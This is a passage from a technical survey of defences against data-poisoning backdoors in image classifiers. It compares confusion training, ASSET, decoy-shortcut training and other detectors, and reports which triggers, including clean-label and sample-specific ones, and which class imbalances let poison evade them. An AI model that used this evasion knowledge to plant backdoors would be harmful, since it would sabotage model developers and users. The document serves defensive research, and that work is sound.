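The clean set must also be free of triggers. Otherwise, step 4 would give the triggered images random labels, and the model would start to unlearn the link that the method relies on. Qi and colleagues suggest that defenders could take and label their own photographs. Gao, Peng and colleagues object in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (2025) that trusted data isn't always available, especially to companies that buy and resell data from many contributors.

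### Datasets without poison

Even when the dataset is clean, confusion training flags 2.2% of CIFAR-10, 3.3% of GTSRB and 4.0% of Ember. With only 250 reserved images, it flags 12.5% of CIFAR-10. The repeated rounds probably contribute, because they always end with 1% of the data, whether or not it contains poison, and the model then trains on those few examples for thousands of steps.

A defender therefore can't tell from the number of flagged images whether an attack has taken place. On clean CIFAR-10 the method flags about 1,100 images, but with 150 BadNets images in the data it flags about 650. The defender would have to search the flagged images for a common pattern, which is difficult if the trigger is invisible.

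Cleaning an unpoisoned dataset also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 94.1% to 92.2%, a larger drop than in any of the poisoned cases in the table. The flagged images, 2.2% of the dataset, may be concentrated in one or two classes. If they all came from a single class, they would make up more than a fifth of it.

### Independent tests and unequal classes

*RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) retested confusion training as a baseline for its own detector, using the official code where available and the recommended settings. On the ordinary version of CIFAR-10, confusion training still found most of the poisoned examples but raised many more false alarms than in the original experiments.

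They also tested confusion training on unequal classes. They kept one class at full size and reduced the other nine to a hundredth of that, then poisoned images from the small classes and labeled them as the large class.

| Attack | Equal classes, true / false positive rate | Classes at 100 to 1, true / false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.9% / 8.7% | 0% / 14.0% |
| Blend | 95.2% / 6.3% | 0% / 4.4% |
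| Trojan | 88.9% / 5.0% | 0% / 2.4% |
| SIG | 92.0% / 19.6% | 0% / 0.1% |
| ISSBA | 95.2% / 11.0% | 6.1% / 7.3% |
| WaNet | 92.6% / 9.5% | 21.6% / 5.2% |

The method fails almost completely when classes are this unequal. Lin and colleagues explain that the model tends to predict the large class for everything, so clean images from that class have a low loss, as poisoned images normally would.

The weights show how this can happen. The large class makes up about 92% of the suspect data. Suppose it makes up only 10% of the reserved set, and $\lambda$ is 20. For a clean image of this class, the right label has a weight of $0.05\times0.92=0.046$, and each wrong label has a weight of $0.95\times0.10/9=0.011$. The right label's weight is about four times as large, so the ranking by loss would fill the later rounds with clean images of the large class and push out the poison. A larger $\lambda$,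 or a reserved set with the same proportions as the suspect data, might help, but Lin and colleagues did not tune the method for unequal classes.

Even a ratio of 2 to 1 reduced the true positive rate for BadNets to 75.1%. Many real datasets are far more unequal. In medical data, for example, healthy cases can outnumber cancers by more than a thousand to one.

### When the backdoor depends on clean features

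Confusion training assumes that the model can still fit the poison after it has lost the clean task. Narcissus, a clean-label attack, violates this assumption. Lin and colleagues found that confusion training detected only 22.1% of the Narcissus poison on the balanced dataset, and Gao, Peng and colleagues also report that it fails against this attack. The attacker optimises the trigger so that a classifier strongly associates it with the target class. Confusion training probably fails because the trigger uses the same features as clean images of that class, and training on the mislabelled images makes the model stop relying on those features.

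All-to-all attacks should cause similar trouble, because they too depend on clean features. *FLARE* groups confusion training with detectors that expect predictions on poisoned images to survive a disturbance of the model or the input. In its tests on BadNets and WaNet, this expectation held for BadNets with a single target class. In the all-to-all and untargeted versions, the model's confidence in its original prediction collapsed for poisoned images much as it did for clean ones. But those tests used other disturbances, and Qi and colleagues found that confusion training still detected 86.6% of the poison in an all-to-all attack. They suggest that poisoned images differ enough from clean ones for the model to keep fitting them, even when it can no longer tell the classes apart.

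## Other training procedures that force poison and clean data apart

Confusion training needs a label for every suspect example and misses most of the Narcissus poison. *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) addresses both problems by training a throwaway model with opposite objectives on trusted and suspect data. The two objectives roughly cancel out on clean images and leave the poison with an unusually high loss.

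### Opposite objectives

Let $D_b$ be the reserved clean set and $D_s$ the suspect dataset. ASSET looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{|D_b|}\sum_{x\in D_b} L_{\min}\big(f_\theta(x)\big)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x\in D_s} L_{\max}\big(f_\theta(x)\big).$$

The loss on the suspect images has a minus sign in the training objective, so training raises it while lowering the loss on the reserved images. Most suspect images are clean and resemble the reserved ones, so training pushes their loss both up and down. The trigger appears only in the suspect images, where training pushes the loss up.

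For the reserved images, the loss is the variance of the $K$ class scores,

$$L_{\text{var}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(z_k-\bar z)^2 ,$$

which is zero when all the scores are equal and doesn't depend on a label. ASSET can use the same loss for the suspect images. If they have labels, it uses cross-entropy instead, which gave good results sooner.

The model ends up giving all classes nearly equal scores on a clean image, so with ten classes each gets a probability of about 10%. For an image of a truck with a trigger and the label "bird", training pushes the probability of "bird" far below 10%, so the loss is much higher than for a clean image. In local gradient ascent and confusion training, however, the poison has the lowest loss.

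Pan and colleagues argue that a perfect detector must exist because poisoned images never occur naturally among clean ones. They cite Le Cam's bound, which implies that two distributions can be told apart without error if they don't overlap. But this doesn't show that the training procedure will find such a detector.

### One clean and one poisoned example

Pan and colleagues found that optimising both objectives at once was unstable, so they alternate between them. Each step lowers the loss on a batch of reserved images, then raises it on a batch of suspect images.

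A toy detector with two class scores, $s$ and $-s$, shows the effect. The variance of its scores is $s^2$. Suppose clean and triggered images use separate weights, $s$ starts at 0.5 for both, and the learning rate is 0.1. The first half of the step lowers the clean image's score to $0.5-0.1\times2\times0.5=0.4$ and leaves the poisoned image's score at 0.5. If 5% of the suspect batch is poisoned, the second half raises the clean image's score to $0.4+0.1\times2\times0.4\times0.95=0.476$ and the poisoned image's score to $0.5+0.1\times2\times0.5\times0.05=0.505$. The table shows the resulting losses for this batch and for one that is 80% poison.

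| Stage | Clean image, 5% poison | Poisoned image, 5% poison | Clean image, 80% poison | Poisoned image, 80% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After the reserved batch | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| After the suspect batch | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| After 20 full steps | 0.03 | 0.37 | below 0.001 | 95 |

(In a real network, a triggered truck shares features with clean trucks, so the reserved batch would also affect its loss.)

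At 5%, the two losses move apart slowly because the poison contributes little to the batch. A long training run would separate them in this toy model, but a real network can memorise individual images. Its loss would then be low on the reserved images and high on all the suspect ones, clean or poisoned.

### Concentrating the poison first

ASSET therefore adds an inner loop that picks out the most suspicious images in each batch, and the outer loop raises the loss on only these images.

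The inner loop uses the outputs of a second model, trained in the ordinary way on the suspect data. A small network $M$, with one hidden layer of 128 units, learns to answer 0 for reserved images and 1 for suspect ones. With $g(x)$ for the second model's output and $B_b$ and $B_s$ for the two batches, it minimises

$$-\frac{1}{|B_b|}\sum_{x\in B_b}\log\big(1-M(g(x))\big)\;-\;\frac{1}{|B_s|}\sum_{x\in B_s}\log M(g(x)).$$

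Clean images appear in both batches, so $M$ can't satisfy both terms for them. If 5% of the suspect data is poisoned, the best output for a clean image is $0.95/(1+0.95)$, or about 0.49. Poisoned images appear only in the suspect batch, so the best output for them is 1. $M$ is kept small to make memorisation harder.

The method rescales the results in each batch with a statistic called adjusted outlyingness and selects the images that score at least 2. It uses this threshold instead of a fixed share because the number of poisoned images varies from batch to batch. Missing some poisoned images is acceptable as long as most of the selected images are poisoned.

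In a test with 5% BadNets poison on CIFAR-10, the outer loop alone had a true positive rate of 39.0% and a false positive rate of 37.3%. Adding the inner loop raised the true positive rate to 99.5% and lowered the false positive rate to 5.2%. (In the main results, the false positive rate for the same attack and poison rate is only 0.55%.) At 20% poison, the outer loop alone found 96.6% of the poisoned examples.

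Very low poison rates should still be a problem. If 25 of 50,000 images are poisoned, about 94% of batches of 128 contain no poison. Lin and colleagues give this as one reason for ASSET's poor results in their tests. Yet Pan and colleagues report that ASSET found all 25 poisoned images with a BadNets trigger and 21 of 25 with a blended trigger.

### Setting the final threshold

After training, ASSET divides the suspect images by their loss. It sets aside the half of the dataset with the highest loss, which should include all the poison if the attacker controls less than half the data. It then fits a normal distribution to the losses of the other half and flags every image in the high-loss half whose loss has a density below $10^{-6}$ under this distribution. Fitting two normal distributions to the whole dataset works badly when poison is rare, because both may fit the clean images.

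This cut-off is less strict than the one-in-a-million threshold it appears to be, because the lower half of a normal distribution has a lower mean and a smaller spread than the whole. If the clean losses are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the cut-off is about 2.3 standard deviations above their true mean, so it flags about 1% of clean images. On a dataset of 50,000 images with no poison, it would raise about 500 false alarms.

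### Results in three kinds of training

Pan and colleagues tested ASSET in ordinary supervised training, self-supervised learning and transfer learning. In self-supervised learning, a network first learns from unlabelled images, and a final layer then learns the classes from a small labelled set. The attacker poisons only the unlabelled images. In transfer learning, the attacker poisons the data used to fine-tune a previously trained model.

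The table shows average true and false positive rates on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 reserved images.

| Training | ASSET | Confusion training | Anti-Backdoor Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, seven attacks | 95.8% / 1.5% | 83.5% / 5.0% | 60.4% / 3.2% |
| Self-supervised, three attacks | 95.0% / 0.5% | Needs labels | 10.7% / 5.5% |
| Transfer, four attacks | 97.2% / 0.5% | 63.8% / 5.3% | 54.7% / 14.5% |

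In supervised training, ASSET's lead over confusion training comes almost entirely from the Narcissus attack. With 25 poisoned images, ASSET found 23, confusion training found none, and the best of the other detectors found three. ASSET also flagged about 170 clean images, so its precision was 12%. Even so, the attack success rate after retraining fell from 99.7% to 9.7%. Confusion training did better against WaNet, with rates of 95.8% and 2.6%, compared with 90.7% and 8.1% for ASSET.

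The self-supervised results in the table are for SimCLR, a method that learns by comparing altered copies of images. With three other self-supervised methods, ASSET found at least 91% of the poison in every test on CIFAR-10 and at least 88.6% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Of the three attacks, only CTRL, which hides its trigger in the image's frequencies, was strong on CIFAR-10. Filtering reduced its success rate with SimCLR from 81.4% to 2.5%.

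Confusion training's low average in transfer learning is partly due to one attack with a blended trigger, which it missed completely. On STL-10, another image dataset, confusion training averaged 94.0% and ASSET 96.8%, but confusion training had a much higher false positive rate (5.9% against 0.3%). In one test on text, ASSET found all the poison in a set of film reviews in which 10% of the examples contained rare trigger words, with a false positive rate of 3.8%.

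Lin and colleagues got much worse results with ASSET. When one CIFAR-10 class was twice as large as each of the others, ASSET found 53.3% of the BadNets poison and flagged 31.4% of the clean images. It still had its main advantage, finding 89.0% of the Narcissus poison compared with 10.6% for confusion training. When the large class was 100 times the size of each of the others, ASSET found at most 21.9% of the poison from any of ten attacks.

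### The reserved set and the question of convergence

ASSET can work with very few trusted images. With ten instead of 1,000, it still found 98.2% of the BadNets poison, at a false positive rate of 1.0%. But, as in confusion training, the trusted images must not contain triggers. One poisoned image among the 1,000 reduced the true positive rate from 99.5% to 85.4%, and ten poisoned images reduced it to 0.2%. This is presumably because the first half of each step then lowers the loss on the trigger too.

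The trusted images also have to resemble the suspect data. On CIFAR-10, ASSET worked almost as well with trusted images from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, as with images from CIFAR-10 itself. With trusted images of traffic signs from GTSRB, it flagged every clean image and none of the poisoned ones.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that they lack an in-depth understanding of how ASSET converges or how much data it needs, and that they can't explain why some losses work better than others. They observed that alternating between the objectives is stable in practice, but they don't prove it. In the toy detector, the poisoned image's loss grows without limit, so training never converges and the result depends on when training stops.

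### Why early loss is less useful without labels

The poor results of Anti-Backdoor Learning in self-supervised learning have a clear explanation. In supervised training, a model can predict the label of a poisoned image from the trigger alone. Contrastive learning, the family of methods that includes SimCLR, has no labels to predict. For an image with internal description $h$, an altered copy of it with description $h^+$, and other images with descriptions $h^-$, the usual loss is

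$$\ell = -\log\frac{e^{h\cdot h^+/\tau}}{e^{h\cdot h^+/\tau}+\sum_{h^-} e^{h\cdot h^-/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is a constant. The loss is low when the network matches the two copies and tells them apart from other images. A trigger that appears in every poisoned image helps to separate them from clean images but not from one another.

The attacker also needs the network to learn the ordinary content of the poisoned images. Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) explain in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* that this content connects the poison to the target class, while the trigger connects the poisoned images to one another. When they tested this by making the trigger stronger, the attack success rate in supervised training rose to about 100% and stayed there. In contrastive learning, it rose and then fell sharply as the trigger drowned out the content.

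In contrastive learning, the loss on poisoned images fell at about the same rate as the loss on clean images, because the network has to learn the trigger and the normal image features from the same images. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, Anti-Backdoor Learning isolated the 1% of images with the lowest loss. These included 92.8% of the poisoned images in supervised training but only 2.4% in contrastive learning. Isolating 5% of the images in contrastive learning caught 39.6% of the poisoned ones. That is about eight times the rate expected by chance, so low loss is still some evidence of poisoning, but only about 8% of the isolated images were poisoned, far too few for the unlearning step.

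The evidence on transfer learning is less clear. With transfer learning, Anti-Backdoor Learning found 54.7% of the poison on CIFAR-10 and 72.3% on STL-10, compared with 60.4% in ordinary training on CIFAR-10. The attacks and poison rates also differed, so these figures don't isolate the effect of transfer learning. One would expect it to narrow the gap between the losses on poisoned and clean images, because a previously trained model can already recognise ordinary objects and its loss on clean images should fall quickly too.

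### A decoy for the backdoor

The decoy-shortcut method of Zhu and colleagues uses the fact that models learn backdoors quickly to keep the backdoor out of the finished model. The defender adds the short side branch from their learning-speed test, called the shortcut, to absorb the backdoor early in training, then removes the branch at the end.

Before training, the gradients of the loss with respect to the shortcut's and the main branch's class scores had almost the same length and direction. Within six epochs, the shortcut's gradient on poisoned images was more than 20 times as long as the main branch's for BadNets, and more than 1,000 times as long for SIG. On clean images, the ratio stayed close to 1.

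The model's prediction is a weighted average of the predictions $P_o$ from the main branch and $P_h$ from the shortcut. The weights depend on their entropies, $E_o$ and $E_h$:

$$P = w_oP_o+w_hP_h, \qquad w_o=\frac{E_o}{E_o+E_h}, \qquad w_h=\frac{E_h}{E_o+E_h}.$$

The less certain branch gets the larger weight. Suppose the shortcut has learned an easy clean image and gives its label a probability of 99%, while the main branch still gives each of the ten classes 10%. Their entropies are 0.08 and 2.30, so the main branch gets 97% of the weight and has to learn the image as well.

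This would also teach the main branch the backdoor, so after the first epoch Zhu and colleagues add terms that push the branches apart. If $f_o$ and $f_h$ are the branches' internal descriptions of an image with label $y$, and $c_o^y$ and $c_h^y$ are each branch's average description of that class in the previous epoch, the full loss is

$$L = \ell(P,y) + \cos(f_o,f_h) - \alpha\|P_o-P_h\|_2 + \big[\cos(f_o,c_h^y)+\cos(f_h,c_o^y)\big] - \cos(f_h,c_h^y).$$

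The second and third terms make the branches represent and classify each image differently. The bracketed expression keeps each branch away from what the other learned in the previous epoch, and the last term keeps the shortcut consistent with its own earlier training.

For a truck image with a trigger and the label "bird", the shortcut quickly learns to predict "bird". The main branch has to predict a different class, which need not be "truck". In one example, it assigned nearly all its probability to another wrong class. Its entropy was then lower than the shortcut's, so nearly all the weight moved to the shortcut. Because the shortcut's prediction matched the label, training no longer pushed the main branch to learn the trigger.

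For a clean image of a truck, the same terms push the shortcut towards a confident wrong answer. Its entropy and weight are therefore low, and the main branch learns the image. In a BadNets test, the shortcut eventually assigned every image to the target class.

All four extra terms matter. Five attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 90.8% of the time on average when all four were removed, and 0.5% of the time when all four were used. When only the bracket was removed, BadNets succeeded 99.7% of the time.

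The method doesn't produce a list of suspect examples. A defender might be able to make one from the branch weights, since $w_h$ ends up high for poisoned images and low for clean ones. They might also flag images whose label is the class the shortcut predicts most often but which the main branch confidently assigns to another class. Zhu and colleagues test neither idea, so the method has no measured true or false positive rate.

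### Results of the decoy method

Zhu and colleagues compared the finished ResNet-18 models with those from other defences. Most attacks poisoned 10% of the data. Each cell shows the average attack success rate, then the accuracy on clean images.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, ten attacks | CIFAR-100, five attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% / 94.5% | 96.2% / 75.2% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 28.2% / 83.7% | 39.3% / 62.5% |
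| Adaptive splitting | 20.5% / 91.3% | 55.0% / 69.7% |
| Progressive isolation | 5.3% / 91.3% | 5.5% / 69.9% |
| Decoy shortcut | 0.4% / 93.4% | 0.01% / 74.4% |

On CIFAR-10, two clean-label attacks, Narcissus and the newer PCBA, account for most of adaptive splitting's average attack success rate. Each succeeded against it more than 92% of the time, while the other eight attacks averaged 2.6%. With the decoy shortcut, Narcissus succeeded 0.3% of the time and PCBA never succeeded.

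Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned three sizes of vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on ImageNet-1k with 10% BadNets poison. The shortcut was a transformer with half as many blocks. The attack success rate fell from 97–98% to at most 0.8% for all three sizes, and accuracy fell by at most 1.3 percentage points. These tests cover only one attack and don't compare the method with any other defence. They are also a relatively easy case, because the main branch could already do the clean task and the shortcut had little to learn except the backdoor.

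The shortcut's size matters much more for complex triggers than for simple ones. On CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-16-1, WaNet succeeded 1.3% of the time with a two-block shortcut, but more than 80% of the time with one block or three. Removing the attention mechanism from the two-block version had the same effect. None of these changes made a difference for BadNets, which supports the idea that a simple branch learns a fixed patch quickly even without help.

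### What each procedure needs

The running times in the table are relative to ordinary training on CIFAR-10. Pan and colleagues measured the first three, and Zhu and colleagues measured the last on a different network.

| | Local gradient ascent | Confusion training | ASSET | Decoy shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted images | None | 2,000 in the main tests | 1,000 in the main tests | None |
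| Labels on the suspect data | Yes | Yes | Optional | Yes |
| Training | One short run | Six models, each followed by confusion steps | One ordinary model and one detector | One run with an extra branch |
| Running time | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Main settings | Loss threshold, share to isolate | Weight $\lambda$, type of network | Two thresholds, length of training | Shortcut size, weight $\alpha$ |
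| Result | A small sample of poison | A list of suspects | A list of suspects | A trained model |

Only ASSET can work without labels on the suspect data. The decoy method needs no trusted data, but it can be hard to tune. Zhu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 for CIFAR-10. On GTSRB, the defence kept failing until they raised $\alpha$ to 2, and they then had to lower it gradually to preserve accuracy. They suggest matching the shortcut to the size of the main network and adjusting it for new attacks. But a defender can't directly tell whether an adjustment has helped, which is also true of the threshold in local gradient ascent.

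Special training may not always be necessary. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains one model in the ordinary way and uses 30 trusted images per class. It reconstructs each suspect image's internal representation as a weighted average of the representations of trusted images with the same label, then looks for a remaining difference that many images in the class share. Across twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, it reports an average true positive rate above 99.5% and a false positive rate below 2%. It also found more poison on average than confusion training. The paper does not compare SCR with ASSET or test it on Narcissus, the attack where ASSET has the clearest advantage.

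## Detection rates by trigger type and poison rate

Most of the detection rates so far come from the researchers who built the detector. They also chose the attacks, poison rates and network, so figures from different papers are hard to compare. Retests by other groups are more informative, and they show that trigger type matters at least as much as poison rate. The attacks below are not designed to evade detectors that monitor training.

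### The retest of Anti-Backdoor Learning

Qi and colleagues ran Anti-Backdoor Learning on CIFAR-10 as a baseline for confusion training. The table shows their results, averaged over three runs, alongside the results Li and colleagues reported when they introduced the method. All figures except the poison rates are attack success rates.

| Attack | Retest, poison rate | Retest, no defence | Retest, after defence | Original, after defence, 1% poison | Original, after defence, 10% poison |
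|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.3% | 100% | 7.7% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Trojan | 0.3% | 99.9% | 3.3% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| Blend | 0.3% | 93.5% | 6.9% | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack | 0.3% | 99.8% | 13.8% | 0% | 0% |
| SIG | 2% | 80.2% | 29.0% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Dynamic | 0.3% | 99.3% | 95.8% | 13.4% | 18.5% |
| ISSBA | 2% | 100% | 99.6% | Not tested | Not tested |

The defence still works against BadNets, Trojan and Blend with only 150 poisoned images in the dataset. It does almost nothing against Dynamic and ISSBA, which give each image a different trigger.

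The poison rate can't be the main reason. BadNets and Dynamic had the same number of poisoned images, and ISSBA had almost seven times as many. In the original tests, Dynamic was slightly easier to remove at 1% than at 10%. The rate may still matter for Dynamic below 1%, which Li and colleagues did not test. It doesn't explain the SIG result, because the defence did far worse in the retest, which used twice as much poison as the original 1% test.

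The two groups also used different networks on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues used WideResNet-16-1, which has fewer than 200,000 weights, while Qi and colleagues used a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million. A larger network may fit clean images sooner, which would narrow the gap in loss between clean and poisoned images. But size by itself doesn't make the method fail. On the ImageNet subset, Li and colleagues used ResNet-34, which is larger than ResNet-18, and the success rate of the SIG attack fell to 0.2% at a 10% poison rate.

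Qi and colleagues also changed the settings. They isolated 0.1% of the data (50 images) after 15 epochs, instead of 1% after 20, and used flooding at a level of 0.3 instead of local gradient ascent at 0.5. The smaller sample should help at low poison rates, since a sample of 500 images can be at most 30% poison when only 150 poisoned images exist. But 50 images might be too few to unlearn a complicated trigger. The flooding level of 0.3 is another possible cause, given how sensitive Gao and colleagues found the method to its threshold.

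The SIG result also varied a great deal between runs. Three success rates with an average of 29.0% and a standard deviation of 31.9 points must include one above 60% and one below 11%, so the same defence with the same settings worked in one run and failed in another.

No test varies the network, the settings and the poison rate separately, so the cause of the gap for Dynamic isn't established. Qi and colleagues also don't report how many of the 50 isolated images were poisoned, so it is unclear whether the isolation or the unlearning failed. The comparison within the retest is more reliable because the network and settings were the same for every attack. Fixed patches and blended images were easy to remove there, but sample-specific triggers were not. That result also contradicts the idea that a model learns stronger attacks faster, because Dynamic and ISSBA both succeeded more than 99%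 of the time without a defence.

The retest also found larger accuracy losses on datasets with no poison. The defence lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 91.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 97.0% to 84.0% on GTSRB. In the original tests, accuracy fell by less than 1.5 percentage points on either dataset. The method always unlearns the images it isolates, and in a clean dataset all of them are good examples.

### Patch triggers

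A patch trigger pairs the same pixels with the same label hundreds of times, so early loss, gradient direction and confusion training should all reveal it. The measurements mostly support this. Early loss was enough to stop BadNets at a 0.3% poison rate, and confusion training found all 150 poisoned images. The main exception is that Wu and colleagues saw loss fall slowly in some BadNets runs, probably because random cropping removed the patch.

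A patch is less conspicuous in another measurement. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, tracked how much a network's last hidden layer retains about its input. They used the mutual information between an image $X$ and its internal description $T$:

$$I(X;T) = \sum_{x,t} p(x,t)\,\log\frac{p(x,t)}{p(x)\,p(t)} .$$

Within a group of images, $I(X;T)$ measures how well one could tell from the network's description $T$ which image $X$ produced it. An ordinary network gives practically every image its own description, so the value would always be $\log n$ for $n$ images. Liu and colleagues therefore added random noise inside the network, which makes similar descriptions hard to tell apart. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs without data augmentation and estimated $I(X;T)$ at several stages.

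With 10% BadNets poisoning, the poisoned images quickly formed their own cluster. Their mutual information stayed higher than that of the clean classes through the end of training. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the network keeping both the trigger and the original image content. The cluster later split into smaller ones, which fits this explanation.

The researchers also scored how far the target class deviated from the clean classes during training. At a 10% poison rate, BadNets scored 0.28 and the five other attacks scored between 0.40 and 0.55. BadNets, which has the most visible trigger and a loss that usually falls quickly, therefore deviated least. The researchers didn't test a detector, and they knew which images were poisoned.

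### Blended and sinusoidal triggers

Blend and SIG triggers cover the whole image, so cropping can't remove them, but early loss should reveal them if they are strong enough. Li and colleagues suggest that they are harder to isolate than a patch because they mix with the background and can resemble patterns in clean images. That fits their results for Blend, which still succeeded 16% to 25% of the time on three datasets after the defence, but not for SIG, whose success rate fell to 5.1% on GTSRB and below 0.2% on the other two.

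The retest reversed the order, with good results against Blend and unstable results against SIG. SIG is also a clean-label attack, so the model can learn many of its poisoned images from their ordinary content. On GTSRB, SIG succeeded 57.5% of the time after the defence, about as often as without one (52.9%).

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the blended poison formed a small, tight cluster early in training, and its mutual information fell almost to zero. The network had kept the trigger and discarded nearly everything else in the images. This should make gradient direction a good signal, because images with the same label, similar predictions and nearly the same internal representation have nearly parallel gradients in the last layer. Wu and colleagues found unusually strong agreement between the gradients of blended poison, but this doesn't show how much of the poison a detector would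 find. Confusion training detected all the Blend and SIG poison in the main tests.

### Warps

In the version of WaNet that Qi and colleagues tested, 5% of the images are poisoned and another 10% are warped but keep their correct labels. The model can't simply learn that a warped image belongs to the target class, so the loss on the poisoned images should fall slowly. Liu and colleagues found that WaNet's poisoned images separated from clean ones only later in training.

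Results for early loss are mixed. On GTSRB, WaNet succeeded 70.0% of the time without a defence and 89.4% of the time after Anti-Backdoor Learning. But when Gao and colleagues used the method with the best threshold for each attack on CIFAR-10, six attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time on average. These included WaNet, so its success rate was at most 13%.

Confusion training doesn't need the model to learn the poison early, and it found 96.5% of the WaNet poison on CIFAR-10. It was somewhat weaker when the trigger was a rotation of the image, which adds no pattern. With 1% of the data poisoned this way, it found 83.6% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the clean ones. After retraining, the rotation attack succeeded 7.2% of the time.

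### Sample-specific triggers

The Dynamic and ISSBA attacks use a different trigger pattern for each image. A model has to learn what these patterns have in common before it can use them, which takes longer than learning a fixed patch. Early loss is therefore the wrong signal for detecting these attacks at low poison rates, as the retest shows.

Confusion training still found nearly all of this poison in the same experiments. The model may have taken longer to learn the trigger, but it did learn it and could retain it.

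Detectors that use a finished model's representations fail on different triggers than detectors that use early loss. Activation Clustering, for example, found none of the Dynamic poison but 93.1% of the ISSBA poison, which is hard to detect from early loss.

### Clean-label poison

The picture's own content helps the model learn a correctly labelled example, whether or not it contains a trigger. Early loss should therefore separate clean-label poison from clean images less well, especially if the attacker has made the pictures hard to classify, as the attack by Turner and colleagues does. In the retest, Anti-Backdoor Learning lowered the attack's success rate to 13.8% but also cut accuracy from 93.6% to 81.7%. A likely reason is that many of the 50 isolated images were clean. Liu and colleagues found that this attack's poison was at first scattered among the clean clusters and gradually merged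 into the target class.

Newer clean-label attacks are a harder test for confusion training. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) compared several defences on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, a tenth of the target class. Their own method, SAGE, doesn't use training behaviour. It needs a few expert-verified images, by default two poisoned and 20 clean, and compares every training image with them using a network trained on a different dataset.

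Three of their attacks use Wicked Oddities, a method that keeps a standard trigger but selects the target-class images in which it will be most effective. The table shows attack success rates.

| Attack | No defence | Confusion training | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 9.9% | 13.1% |
| Wicked Oddities with a BadNets patch | 89.7% | 80.7% | 27.2% |
| Wicked Oddities with a blended image | 93.8% | 56.8% | 46.2% |
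| Wicked Oddities with the SIG wave | 93.7% | 76.1% | 34.0% |

An ordinary patch can therefore defeat confusion training if the attacker chooses the right images to poison. The method may have had trouble because these images are hard to classify without the trigger, but Han and colleagues don't test this.

The Narcissus result is surprising because confusion training found none of the poison when Pan and colleagues tested it with 25 poisoned images. Han and colleagues used 20 times as many, which may have made it easier for the model to keep the trigger. Alternatively, the method may have removed a large part of the target class, including clean images, which would make the model less likely to predict that class. The drop in accuracy from 95.2% to 91.5% is consistent with this second explanation. Han and colleagues don't report how many images confusion training removed, so we can't tell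 from their results which explanation is right.

### Targeted poison without a trigger

Here the poisoned examples share no pattern, so the model has nothing to learn unusually fast. They all affect the same test image, so gradient direction should be the best signal. Han and colleagues tested this with EPIC, Yang and colleagues' method, which drops examples with isolated gradients. They ran three attacks with 500 poisoned images and three limits on how much the attacker could change a pixel (8, 16 and 22 brightness levels). The ranges below cover all three limits.

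| | Feature Collision | Bullseye Polytope | Gradient Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Transfer | Transfer | From scratch |
| Success, no defence | 15–35% | 95–100% | 75–100% |
| Success, EPIC | 0% | 0–15% | 5–10% |
| Success, confusion training | 5–20% | 25–70% | 10–15% |
| Success, SAGE | 0% | 0% | 0–5% |
| Poisoned images EPIC removed | 374–454 | 427–481 | 57–60 |
| All images EPIC removed | about 9,200 | about 9,300 | 19,400–20,200 |

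Each setting had 20 trials, so a difference of 5 percentage points is a single trial.

EPIC stopped most of the attacks. Against Gradient Matching, it removed only about 12% of the poisoned images, along with about 40% of the clean ones. Removing the same number of images at random would have caught more of the poison, yet the attack nearly always failed. This may be because most of the poison was harmless. Yang and colleagues had found that this attack could succeed with only the 8% of its poisoned images that had isolated gradients. But Han and colleagues did not check which poisoned images EPIC had removed, or whether a model trained on a random 60% of the data would also resist the attack.

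A defence can therefore succeed despite a low true positive rate, and a high rate does not guarantee success. Against Bullseye Polytope with a pixel limit of 16, EPIC removed 481 of the 500 poisoned images on average, but the attack still succeeded in 3 of 20 trials.

The defended and undefended accuracy figures for Gradient Matching may not be comparable. SAGE removed fewer than 900 of the 50,000 images, but accuracy was about 90%, compared with 95% without a defence. Deep k-NN, another baseline, removed fewer than 250 images, and accuracy fell by a similar amount. Removing so few images shouldn't lower accuracy by 5 percentage points, so the defended and undefended models may have been trained differently.

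Evidence on early loss is limited. Li and colleagues applied Anti-Backdoor Learning to their version of Feature Collision and lowered the attack's success rate from 88.5% to 0.1%, but they poisoned 10% of the dataset, far more than targeted attacks usually need.

### The effect of the poison rate

Lowering the poison rate has two opposite effects on Anti-Backdoor Learning. The model learns the trigger more slowly, so the isolated sample is likely to contain more clean images. But unlearning becomes easier because fewer poisoned images remain to reinforce the backdoor. The second effect seems to have been stronger in the original tests, where the defence did at least as well at a 1% poison rate as at 10% against all six attacks. The first effect can be stronger at even lower rates or with harder triggers.

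Attackers can't always use a very low poison rate. When Qi and colleagues tested different rates, they used at least 1% poison for ISSBA and at least 2% for WaNet, because these attacks failed with less. This supports Li and colleagues' argument that attackers need more poison when a trigger is hard to learn. But the extra poison doesn't necessarily expose the attack, as the ISSBA results at 2% show.

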